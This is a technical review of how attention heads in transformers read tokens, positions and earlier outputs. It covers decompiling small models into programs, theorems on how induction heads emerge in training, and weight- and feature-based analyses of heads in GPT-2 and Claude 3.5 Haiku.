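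The heads in the extracted programs read varied combinations of inputs. Each row of the table describes one head, and a dash means the head's attention doesn't depend on that input.

| Task | Query | Key | Value | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique copying, first layer | Positions | Positions | Tokens | The preceding token |
| Unique copying, second layer | Tokens | First head's output | Tokens | The next token to write |
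| Most frequent token | – | – | Tokens | The share of each token |
| Brackets, depth four | – | – | Tokens | The shares of a, b and the start marker |
| Sorting | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens | Mostly the next larger number |
| Strings with an even number of a's | – | Tokens | Positions | The position of the start marker |
| Interleaved majority | Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Tokens | Shares over every third position |

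The sorting head can convey either a particular number or how widely its attention is spread. At each output step, it attends most to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the head at 4 retrieves mostly 9. At 15 there is no larger number, so the attention spreads out, and an MLP responds to the diffuse result by producing the end marker. The order of the numbers is stored only in the learned table that compares queries with keys, and a predicate matrix would struggle to express it.

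In the interleaved majority task, three strings of zeros and ones alternate position by position, and the model must report the more common digit in each string. The program extracted from a four-layer model keeps two of the four score terms in its attention head. The position term selects every third position, and the token term shifts attention from the special markers to the digits. A classification that allows only one query variable and one key variable per head would omit one of these terms.

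Heads can also change what they read late in training without an obvious change in performance. Huang and colleagues studied a model that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. At training step 3,300, the second-layer head added two comparisons. One matched the current token with the token before each candidate position, and the other matched the preceding token with the token two places before the candidate. By the end of training, an MLP had combined the current token and the two before it into one variable, which the second-layer head used as query, key and value. The head's key therefore came from an earlier MLP instead of from earlier heads.

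Pruning removed all the heads for three of the nine formal languages with successful programs. For the language of strings made of any number of 1s, the program is a single line that always allows another 1 or the end of the string. The trained model still has a head with an attention pattern, but the program doesn't use it.

### Models that generalise to longer inputs

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a conjecture about length generalisation, a model's ability to handle longer inputs than those it saw in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* had proposed that transformers generalise this way on tasks with short RASP programs. Extracting such programs from trained models would give much more direct evidence that the models use them.

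They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The models had one, two or four layers and as many heads per layer, and they kept the one that generalised best on each task. Of the 28 tasks, 11 were algorithmic and 17 were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of correctly nested brackets.

| Type of task | Generalised | Generalised and decompiled | Did not generalise | Did not generalise but decompiled |
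|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated tokens, finding whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and binary addition.

Models trained on the same task give more convincing evidence of a link between length generalization and decompilability. For unique copying, a two-layer model with one head per layer scored 100% on lengths up to 50 and 99.1% on lengths from 101 to 150. A four-layer model with four heads per layer also scored 100% on the short inputs but fell to 0% on the long ones. Huang and colleagues could decompile the small model but not the large one.

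The method may make this link look stronger than it is. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that fails on long inputs may produce outputs too erratic for any short program to reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that did almost perfectly on training lengths but poorly on longer inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, three passed the layer normalization test, but the other three still had match accuracies near zero. The choice of test inputs therefore explains only some of the failures.

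Each of these models also failed early, when Huang and colleagues made layer normalization linear, before they had a program to simplify. Strictly speaking, the results therefore link generalisation with how well a model tolerates this change. But even with the original layer normalization, most of the models still needed many of their connections, which suggests that their computations really were more tangled.

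The models for the five formal languages that generalised but could not be decompiled also needed normal layer normalization. One of these languages was bracket strings with a maximum depth of three, although the method worked for depths two, four and twelve. Depth three is not a special kind of problem, so this failure probably comes from the particular model that training produced.

Repeated training runs weaken the link between generalisation and decompilability a little further. Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled into programs, but the two groups differed. None of the ten interleaved majority models reached the 90% threshold for generalisation, yet two of them could be decompiled. All ten models for copying strings with unique pairs generalised,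 but only seven could be decompiled.

The programs were fairly consistent across models. All ten models trained on the most-frequent-token task yielded the same program, even though pruning left seven different sets of connections between components. Models can share a program while using different heads because a program records which variables interact, not which numbered head is involved. Classifying variables may therefore be more reliable than comparing heads with the same number across separately trained models. Agreement was weaker for copying a list backwards, where nine models yielded four different programs.

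### Small models with absolute positions

Huang and colleagues used models with absolute position embeddings, in which each position has its own learned vector. They chose this design mainly because the theory of length generalisation is best developed for it. The split into four terms relies on the design, because the split assumes that the position vector is added to the token's vector at the start. Large language models more often use other position encodings.

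The extracted programs are also sufficient but not complete explanations of the models. The pruning penalty favours removing a duplicate head if another can do its job, so the original model may have several heads that compute the same frequencies even if the program has only one. Different pruning settings can also produce different programs from the same model, and the project page for *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, lets readers compare shorter and longer versions. The differences were usually modest. For 17 of 21 models, every pruning run that passed the threshold kept either a subset or a superset of the connections in the published program.

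Replacing the learned tables with simple patterns makes the programs easier to read, but it can also make them less faithful to the models. Average match accuracy stayed at 95%, but two of the published programs ended below the 90% threshold. A counting program fell from 94% to 86%, and an interleaved majority program fell from 92% to 80%.

Huang and colleagues do not expect a whole language model to reduce to a short RASP program, because its training data cover too many tasks. They think it might contain short programs for individual tasks, and they cite induction heads in real language models as an encouraging sign. To find these programs, researchers would have to separate one task from everything else the model does. Each model in these experiments had learned only one task.

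## Theory of how heads come to read positions, tokens and earlier outputs

The unique copying model learned an induction mechanism, although its design did not force its heads to read one variable at a time. Its first head matched positions, and its second matched the current token with a token the first head had copied. Several groups have tried to prove why gradient descent leads to this arrangement.

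Part of the reason lies in the task rather than in training. After A, B, …, A, the correct continuation is B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at first, so the task takes two layers. This doesn't explain why training puts position matching first, because the reverse order could also work. The first head could match tokens to find the earlier A and copy its position to the end of the sequence. The second head could then use that position to attend to the next token, B.

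### A stream that keeps every term apart

The proofs mostly concern a simplified model called a disentangled transformer. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, based it on Friedman and colleagues' idea of appending each head's output to the stream. With one head per layer, the stream at position $i$ starts as the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and then grows:

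$$h^{(0)}_i = [\,t_i\,;\,p_i\,], \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \left[\,h^{(\ell-1)}\,;\ \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\mathrm{mask}\!\left(h^{(\ell-1)}A^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)\top}\right)\right)h^{(\ell-1)}\right].$$

The attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ combines the query and key matrices and may contain any real numbers. The model has no MLPs. It also has no read gates, so a head can compare any mixture of variables. A head averages everything in the stream rather than selecting a particular value, and later matrices determine which parts of the result matter.

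The number of terms therefore doubles at each layer:

| Stage | Terms added | Total terms |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Own token, own position | 2 |
| After the first head | The first head's averages of tokens and positions | 4 |
| After the second head | The second head's averages of all four earlier terms | 8 |

Huang and colleagues used this same expansion for decompilation. The first head's attention matrix has four blocks, the second head's has 16, and the output matrix has eight. In a Transformer Program, each head would add only one variable.

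Nichani and colleagues prove that any standard attention-only transformer without layer normalization has a disentangled counterpart with the same depth, number of heads and outputs. The two models can still learn differently, because the conversion multiplies several trained matrices into one, and gradient descent on the product can follow a different path from gradient descent on the factors.

### Storing the structure of the data

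Nichani and colleagues study sequences with a hidden causal graph. Each position has at most one parent, an earlier position whose token influences the token at that position. The graph is the same for all sequences, but each sequence has its own table of transition probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$, the chance that a position contains $s'$ if its parent contains $s$. The last token is random, and the model must predict what would follow it under that sequence's table. The model can learn the graph during training, but it has to estimate the table from the sequence.

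If every position's parent is the position before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. In the sequence d, a, b, d, a, c, a, an induction head at the final a can attend equally to the b and the c that followed the earlier a's, and predict each with probability 1/2. This head averages over all earlier matches, whereas the induction head in the learned Transformer Program selects the nearest.

When Nichani and colleagues trained all the blocks of a two-layer disentangled transformer from zero, only three became large:

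- In the first layer, the block that compares positions with positions came to match the causal graph.
- In the second layer, the block that compares the current token with the first head's copied token became close to an identity matrix.
- In the output matrix, the large block read the token that the second head had fetched.

Without gates, each head thus came to depend on essentially one query variable and one key variable. Across 20 random graphs, first-layer attention to the parent averaged 0.837. A transformer with an ordinary residual stream and an MLP also learned average attention patterns that resembled the graph.

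Nichani and colleagues prove their theorem for a narrower case. They fix the output block and set every attention block to zero except the two that grew in the experiments. They then train the position block, followed by the token block, using the exact average loss over all possible sequences. The token block starts with a slight preference for identical tokens.

They also make assumptions about the data. No transition may be too unlikely, and a parent must have some influence on its child. The distribution of tables must treat all tokens alike, and its average must make every token equally likely to follow every other. A fixed share of positions must have parents. Under these conditions, suitable learning rates and training times exist for which

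$$L - L^{*} \lesssim \frac{\log T}{T_{\mathrm{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}}, \qquad \text{attention to the parent} \ge 1 - O(1/T).$$

Here $L^{*}$ is the lowest possible loss, $T$ is the sequence length, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\gamma$ measures by how much the data satisfy the assumptions. The effective length $T_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves in any tree of the graph. For a Markov chain it equals $T$, but if nearly all positions share one parent, it is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The trained model also works on transition tables absent from its training data, if no entry is too small.

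In the terms of Transformer Programs, Nichani and colleagues set the read gates by hand and prove that training finds the predicates. Their theorem explains which positions the first head learns to match, but not why it reads positions instead of tokens. This omission is large because the read gates were among the hardest parts to learn in Friedman and colleagues' experiments on reversing sequences.

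### Why the gradient favours the parent

At the start of training, the first head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones. Suppose training slightly raises the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$. Position $i$ now receives a little more of the token $s_j$. If $s_j$ equals the last token of the sequence, the second head attends a little more to position $i$ and assigns a higher probability to its token, $s_i$. This lowers the loss only if $s_i$ is likely to follow $s_j$.

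Nichani and colleagues calculate the average benefit, up to a common factor and a small error:

$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s' \mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1 .$$

The fraction is large when the probability of $s'$ after $s$ is well above its overall frequency $\mu_\pi(s')$. If $j$ is the parent of $i$, $g_{ij}$ equals the chi-squared mutual information between their tokens, a measure of how strongly they depend on each other. The token at any other earlier position is related to $s_i$ only through the parent. Information cannot increase along such a chain (the data processing inequality), and under the assumptions here it strictly decreases, so the parent has the largest $g_{ij}$.

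Suppose, for example, that a Markov chain has two tokens. In half the sequences, each token repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, and in the other half, each token differs from the one before it with probability 0.9. The formula gives 0.64 for the previous position and 0.41 for the position three places back. For the position two places back, it gives 0.51 in the repeating sequences and −0.51 in the alternating ones, which average to zero. The values for the current position also average to zero.

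If all the sequences were of the repeating kind, the current position would get 0.8, more than its parent, and the head would learn to attend to the current position. The argument needs the assumption about average transition probabilities to rule this out.

The softmax amplifies the parent's initial advantage. Each score grows in proportion to its current attention weight and to how far its benefit $g_{ij}$ exceeds the weighted average for that row. The parent's score rises fastest, which increases its weight, until the parent receives nearly all the attention. At positions without a parent, the benefit is zero everywhere and attention stays roughly uniform. After the first layer has settled, the second stage of training strengthens the matching of identical tokens.

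For the case where each position has several parents, Nichani and colleagues construct a solution that gives each parent its own first-layer head. Training reached this solution in three examples. They had to initialize the weights to small random values, because heads that start identical would receive identical gradients. They have no proof for this case.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove that separate heads can learn separate parents under a modified training objective. Maximizing ordinary mutual information can make all the heads learn the same parent, so their objective associates each head with the transition probabilities for a different parent. The model is a single attention layer that again compares only positions, and it isn't trained to predict the next token. The result is therefore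 better evidence about how to recover a graph with attention than about how heads specialize in a language model.

### What symmetry rules out

Muşat and colleagues leave all the blocks free and train both layers together. Their model receives item-label pairs, followed by one of the items, and must return that item's label. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of length $D$, redrawn for each sequence so that the model can't memorize any pair. A fixed matrix $M$ maps each item's position vector to its label's position vector.

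Muşat and colleagues prove that training from zero on the exact average loss can change the model's $28D^2$ weights in only 19 independent ways. In their proof, rotating all the item and label vectors together doesn't change the data's distribution, so it can't change the average gradient either. A block that compares these vectors can therefore only be a multiple of the identity matrix. Blocks that compare positions may also contain multiples of $M$, and blocks that compare a token with a position must stay at zero.

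In this setting, no head can learn the mixed comparisons that some Transformer Programs use, with a position as the query and a token as the key. But the 19 remaining possibilities include both orders for an induction mechanism. In the usual order, the first head matches positions. In the other, the first head matches tokens and copies a position, which the second head uses as its query. The three numbers that grew large in the experiments were those for the usual order. Muşat and colleagues observed this pattern but did not prove it.

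When they allowed only these three numbers to change, the mechanism emerged in much the same way and slightly faster. They prove that, in this simplified model, the numbers emerge in a fixed order and the total time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length should make the process take about four times as long.

### Deeper models and competing circuits

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the symmetry argument to any number of layers and heads. It considers tasks whose input is a list of short blocks, including pair lookup, chains of lookups and predicting repeated phrases. Each block starts at a random offset, so heads can use distances within a block but not fixed absolute positions.

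They prove that if a model's weights start as a combination of only certain simple operations, gradient descent keeps them that way, so the set of all such combinations is an invariant manifold. The operations include matching a token with itself or with a token it often appears with, and matching a position with itself or an earlier one, applied to embeddings or to the outputs of earlier heads. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 of these operations, each a direction in weight space.

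In experiments, Musat and colleagues saw models that started off the manifold move towards it, but the theorem does not show that this will happen. The proof also assumes that tokens with habitual partners are interchangeable, that embeddings are orthogonal and that each head writes to its own fixed part of the stream. Musat and colleagues argue that the result extends to MLPs and layer normalization, but only sketch how it might apply when the value matrices are trained.

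Their analysis also gives a reason why a head may be slow to read earlier outputs. If a token usually has the same successor, the model can memorize the pair and needs no induction head. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that use rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and $f_v$ the share of common-token queries with an unusual answer. Once memorization is complete, the gradient for the induction head shrinks to approximately

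$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former size. If both shares are 10%, only 19% remains. Repetition has the opposite effect. In a long context, if the relevant pair appears $b$ times, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

With three layers and one head in each, an induction mechanism can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. In experiments, the initial weights determined which one emerged, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. Large initial weights in a circuit were not enough to explain why it emerged. The second head may therefore match positions in one model and the first head's output in another, even if the models share a design and task. Anyone who profiles a head's inputs in a single training run could easily mistake an effect of the initial weights for a general rule about the layer.

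### Choosing a structure in context

In Nichani and colleagues' task, the causal graph never changes. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) vary the graph between sequences and keep the transition probabilities fixed. In some sequences each token depends on the one just before it, and in others on the one two or three places back. The model has to infer this distance, called the lag, from the sequence.

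They construct a three-layer disentangled transformer that does so for any set of consecutive lags. Its first head compares positions to restrict attention to the possible lags and compares tokens to measure how likely each transition is. For example, if the lag is either 1 or 2, and the current token has a probability of 0.1 given the previous token and 0.3 given the one before that, the attention weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Because the head also averages one-hot position vectors, it writes these weights into the residual stream as evidence for each lag.

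The second layer has as many heads as lags. These heads match positions with positions and average the evidence over the sequence. The last head combines these averages into a score for each lag and attends to the token at the corresponding distance. D'Angelo and colleagues call this last head a selective induction head because the context determines which structure it follows.

D'Angelo and colleagues prove that such a transformer exists, but not that training produces it. The method also works only if the correct lag has the highest average evidence. They prove that this holds in some special cases, including any two lags, and otherwise check it numerically. Their trained three-layer models, both disentangled and standard, performed as well as the construction when they had enough heads. The models' attention closely matched the construction's in the first and third layers but differed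 somewhat in the second. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads they tried. When the second layer had only one head, trained models did better than the single-head construction, using a method that the researchers couldn't interpret.

### Counts and ordinary text

None of these theorems concerns a task whose answer is a count. The second head in Nichani and colleagues' model outputs relative frequencies, but its softmax discards the number of matches, which the task doesn't require. The last head in the selective construction reads averaged quantities from earlier heads, but the proof for that construction doesn't cover training. We therefore have no comparable explanation of why a numerical head in a Transformer Program would learn to count tokens, or why a later head would add up those counts.

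The guarantees about training also assume exact average gradients and highly symmetrical synthetic data, and most leave out MLPs and layer normalization. The latter omission may matter, since Huang and colleagues found trained models that stopped working when layer normalization was made linear. In ordinary text, the words that a word depends on are rarely at fixed positions, apart from its immediate neighbours. The gradient argument therefore plausibly explains previous-token heads in language models, but it is a much weaker guide to heads that follow a sentence's grammar or meaning.

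## Tracing head inputs through the weights and features of language models

The directions in a language model's residual stream are unlabelled, and the exact expansion that works for small models has too many terms to write out for a large one. Researchers therefore look for overlap between the directions one component writes to and those a later head reads from. They can compare the weights alone, or first break the activations into features with recognizable meanings and then test which features a head responds to.

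### Two matrices per head

A head's query and key matrices affect its behaviour only through their product, and so do its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe each head with two matrices. With vectors written as columns, these are

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the query-key matrix gives the attention scores and the output-value matrix gives what the head writes:

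$$S_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

In GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works in 64. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have rank at most 64. A head can therefore read at most 64 independent directions for each of its query, key and value. Anything in the stream at right angles to all those directions has no effect on the head.

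An earlier head can affect a later one through any of these three inputs. In the table, (1) marks the earlier head and (2) the later one.

| Kind of composition | What the earlier output changes | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Where the later head attends from a given position | $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
| Key | Which positions attract the later head's attention | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |
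| Value | What the later head moves | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ |

Value composition only joins one movement of information to another. Elhage and colleagues call the result a virtual attention head, with the attention pattern $A^{(2)}A^{(1)}$. For example, two previous-token heads together fetch the token from two positions back. They often see heads that attend one position back but not two, and suggest that virtual heads may already provide the information from two positions back. Query and key composition cannot be reduced to a single head in this way, because they change the attention pattern itself.

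### Scoring composition

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each of which could compose in three ways, so researchers need a measure that finds the strong connections for them. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

where $W_1$ is the earlier head's output-value matrix and $W_2$ is the matrix that multiplies it in the table. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it can never exceed 1.

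Take a stream with only two dimensions. The earlier head copies the first dimension and ignores the second. The later head compares the second dimension at the query position with the first dimension at the key position:

$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0\\0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\1&0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The products for key and query composition are

$$W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\1&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)\top}W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0\\0&0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

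Both original matrices have a norm of 1, so the score is 1 for key composition and 0 for query composition. The earlier head writes to the dimension that the later head uses for keys, but not to the one used for queries.

Unrelated heads rarely score 0, because random directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For random rank-one matrices in two dimensions, this average is about 0.64, so the example's key score is 0.36 above the baseline. In 768 dimensions, a typical random score is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so a raw score of 0.1 would be high.

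### The two-layer result of 2021 and its correction

Elhage and colleagues applied the score to a two-layer model without MLPs. The strongest composition was between a single first-layer head and the keys of several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads were induction heads, which kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens. Elhage and colleagues also multiplied the matrices along the full path from a token, through the previous-token head, to an induction head's key. The resulting matrix had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that tokens tend to match themselves, as induction requires.

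Their original diagram showed almost no other composition, but the software had wrongly moved factors from one end of the matrix product to the other before taking the norm. This preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. In the two-dimensional example, the correct product for key composition is $W_Q^{\top}W_K W_O W_V$, which gives a score of 1. The faulty order $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^{\top}$ gives 0, because the later head's query reads a different dimension from the one the earlier head copies.

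The faulty score therefore favoured pairs in which the later query and the earlier value read the same directions. An induction head and its previous-token head both read the identity of a token, so the bug made induction stand out and hid other connections. The original diagram showed one sender and a few receivers. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head matters as much as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

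### Why a score can mislead

Even a correct score describes only the weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on the vectors that pass through them. In the two-dimensional example, if the earlier head only attends to positions whose first dimension is 0, it writes nothing and the connection carries no information. The score for key composition is still 1, because the norm counts every direction the weights could use, whether or not any input uses it.

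The score also ignores the rescaling step of layer normalization, which reduces the effect of an earlier head's output whenever the rest of the residual stream is large. Elhage and colleagues can fold most of layer normalization into the neighbouring weights, but not this step. The rescaling also makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

Components also share directions. If two heads write to the same direction, a later head that reads it will have a high score with both, even if only one matters for the task. Another component may cancel what the earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons and heads that seem to read information and write back its negative.

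A large head can also hide a narrow connection. Suppose an earlier head writes equally strongly to 64 directions, a later head reads equally strongly from 64 directions, and they share exactly one. Their score is $1/64$, or 0.016, which is below the random baseline of 0.036 even though the connection along the shared direction is perfect.

### Single directions in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. They started with pairs of heads that earlier research had shown to interact, and found that these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They then split each head's matrix with singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of rank-one pieces:

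$$W = \sum_{r=1}^{64} s_r\, u_r v_r^{\top}.$$

Each piece of an output-value matrix reads one direction, $v_r$, and writes one direction, $u_r$, with strength $s_r$. Researchers can score each piece separately against a later head. In the example with one shared direction, the matching piece would score 0.125, well above the baseline.

Merullo and colleagues studied heads that complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads read this signal and send another to a mover head. The second signal steers the mover head away from "John", and it copies "Mary". Merullo and colleagues tested one case of each kind of composition. They label heads by layer and number, so head 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8.

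| Kind | Earlier head | Later head | Pieces that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Duplicate-token head 3.0 | Inhibition heads | Two |
| Query | Inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | Mover head 9.9 | One in each inhibition head |
| Key | Previous-token head 4.11 | Induction head 5.5 | None |

For head 8.6, the best piece scored 5 standard deviations above the average. However, the method failed on the connection that had been clearest in the 2021 model, probably because that connection carries more information. One direction is enough for an inhibition head to indicate which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token in a large vocabulary, and a single direction has little capacity for that.

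Merullo and colleagues tested whether the narrow connections matter by deleting them from the weights and measuring how much more the mover head attends to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the top piece of one inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced a head's output with a chosen point along its line. Moving the point one way shifted the mover head's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second. This happened regardless of which name came first, so the line encodes a position in a list rather than the identity of a name.

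Swapping these directions between two nearly identical sentences removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, but made it choose the other name only 35% of the time. The directions are a main route for the signal, but evidently don't fully determine the answer on their own.

The same mechanism became less reliable as lists grew longer. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one missing, and asked for the missing object. Three pieces from the inhibition heads span a three-dimensional space, and different regions of it directed the mover head to different places in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. When the researchers set the three pieces to the region for the correct object, accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%, so the model could represent the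 right position but did not always do so.

They also recovered much of the circuit from the weights alone, starting from one known piece. But they found strong connections of uncertain function too. One piece of head 8.3 scored highly with the mover head, yet deleting it changed the mover head's preference between names by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, adding its direction to the stream had inconsistent effects. A high score for one direction is a good reason to investigate a connection, but it doesn't show what the connection does or whether a given task depends on it.

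The method has a more basic limit in newer models, many of which use rotary position embeddings. These rotate queries and keys by amounts that depend on their positions, so no single query-key matrix applies to every pair of positions. Merullo and colleagues suggested comparing the query and key matrices separately but did not try it. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead look for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a specific token when the model processes actual inputs.

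### From directions to features

The singular directions of a matrix need not mean anything to a person. Sparse autoencoders offer another set of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries, called features, often respond to something recognizable, such as a particular word or the end of a web address. If feature $a$ has direction $d_a$ and is active with strength $f_a(x_i)$ at position $i$, then

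$$x_i \approx \sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a, \qquad S_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\; d_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_b .$$

The attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position. The decompilation of small models used the same expansion with tokens and positions, which made it exact. The learned dictionary used here leaves an error and is much larger. A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million possible pairs per head.

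In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these pairs to readable rules. The group includes all three developers of Transformer Programs, but here they studied GPT-2 small without modifying it. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on each head's output. For each output feature, they looked for the input features that activate it.

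Two scores computed from the weights give a first estimate of how a query feature and a key feature affect an output feature. The attention score, $d_a^{\top}W_{QK}d_b$, measures how strongly the pair attracts attention. The value score measures how much the key feature raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and paired each with the 100 query features that had the highest attention scores for it. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by each pair's effect on the output, measured on a little training data.

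The simplest extracted rules are skip-grams, in which an earlier item followed at any distance by a current one promotes the output feature. One output feature in the first layer is active when "If" occurs earlier and the current token is "then". The key feature for "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with "then", and the pairing of "If" and "then" explains most of the output feature's behaviour. Describing other features takes longer lists of keys and queries. For a feature that responds to text about cars, the keys include "vehicle" and "truck", and the queries include "cruise" and "sober".

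To test the rules, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues predicted that an output feature would be active whenever one of its listed pairs occurred. About 100 skip-grams described most features well, although features in higher layers needed more rules and were described less well. The test was fairly lenient because it compared the examples that activated a feature most with random text that didn't activate it at all. Random text rarely contains near misses that would expose an overly broad rule.

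### Absence and counting

A skip-gram can fail because another token competes for attention. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but it is much weaker if the address contains "twitter". The key feature for "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but its value score is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://". If the head divided its attention equally between the two, the average value score would fall from 0.119 to 0.056. So "twitter" weakens the feature mostly by drawing attention away from "://", and only slightly through its own negative value score.

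Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues call this an absence rule, and the competing item a distractor. To find distractors, they took each output feature's strongest pair and searched for another key that receives more attention from the same query but has a negative value score. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained the skip-gram pattern also contained a distractor, and the output feature was weaker on average in those examples. In the first layer, they also inserted the distracting word into real examples one to four times, and each extra copy weakened the feature further.

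They give inconsistent figures for the share of features with a distractor (more than a quarter, more than a third and a majority), though they do find more in higher layers. Distractors are also rare in text, which makes these rules easy to miss. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, which are the least likely to contain whatever suppresses it.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found a feature in head 10 of the first layer that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A softmax head could produce such a response with the start-marker method that RASP programs use for counting. With a value of 1 for "games" and 0 for the marker, one, two and three occurrences give 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and a feature that requires more than 0.6 would be active from the second occurrence on.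 If a head instead gives equal attention to $p$ supporting words with value 1 and $m$ opposing words with value −1, the average is

$$\frac{p-m}{p+m},$$

which is positive only if the supporting words outnumber the opposing ones. These are illustrations of how counting could work. The evidence for the "games" feature is a set of example passages, and Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues isolated only a few such cases.

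Counting rules make the division between categorical and numerical heads less clear. Skip-gram rules resemble categorical heads, since under them a single matching key determines the output. A head with a counting feature reads word identities but outputs a quantity, like the frequency heads in the decompiled programs. That quantity levels off as the count grows, whereas a numerical head's sum does not. Because the researchers described each GPT-2 head with 2,048 output features, the same head could count for one feature and match a single token for another, so the division applies more naturally to features than to whole heads.

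The search for rules assumes that the feature that attracts attention also supplies the value. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues point out that this fails for a feature that is active after adjectives, because the head would find the previous token by its position and then read its word class. This matters for any comparison with Transformer Programs, because first-layer categorical heads in the input profile most often matched positions and copied tokens. The rules may therefore miss some of the simplest things heads do.

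### Which features made a head attend

A rule is meant to hold across all inputs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, instead explains individual prompts. The researchers expand each attention score of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, into pairs of features and list the pairs by size. They call these QK attributions. A second calculation, head loading, shows which heads carried a given feature from one position to another:

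$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\, \left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right) A^{h}_{ts} .$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the source and target features, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention from target to source. Head loadings show which heads matter on a prompt, and QK attributions show why those heads attended where they did.

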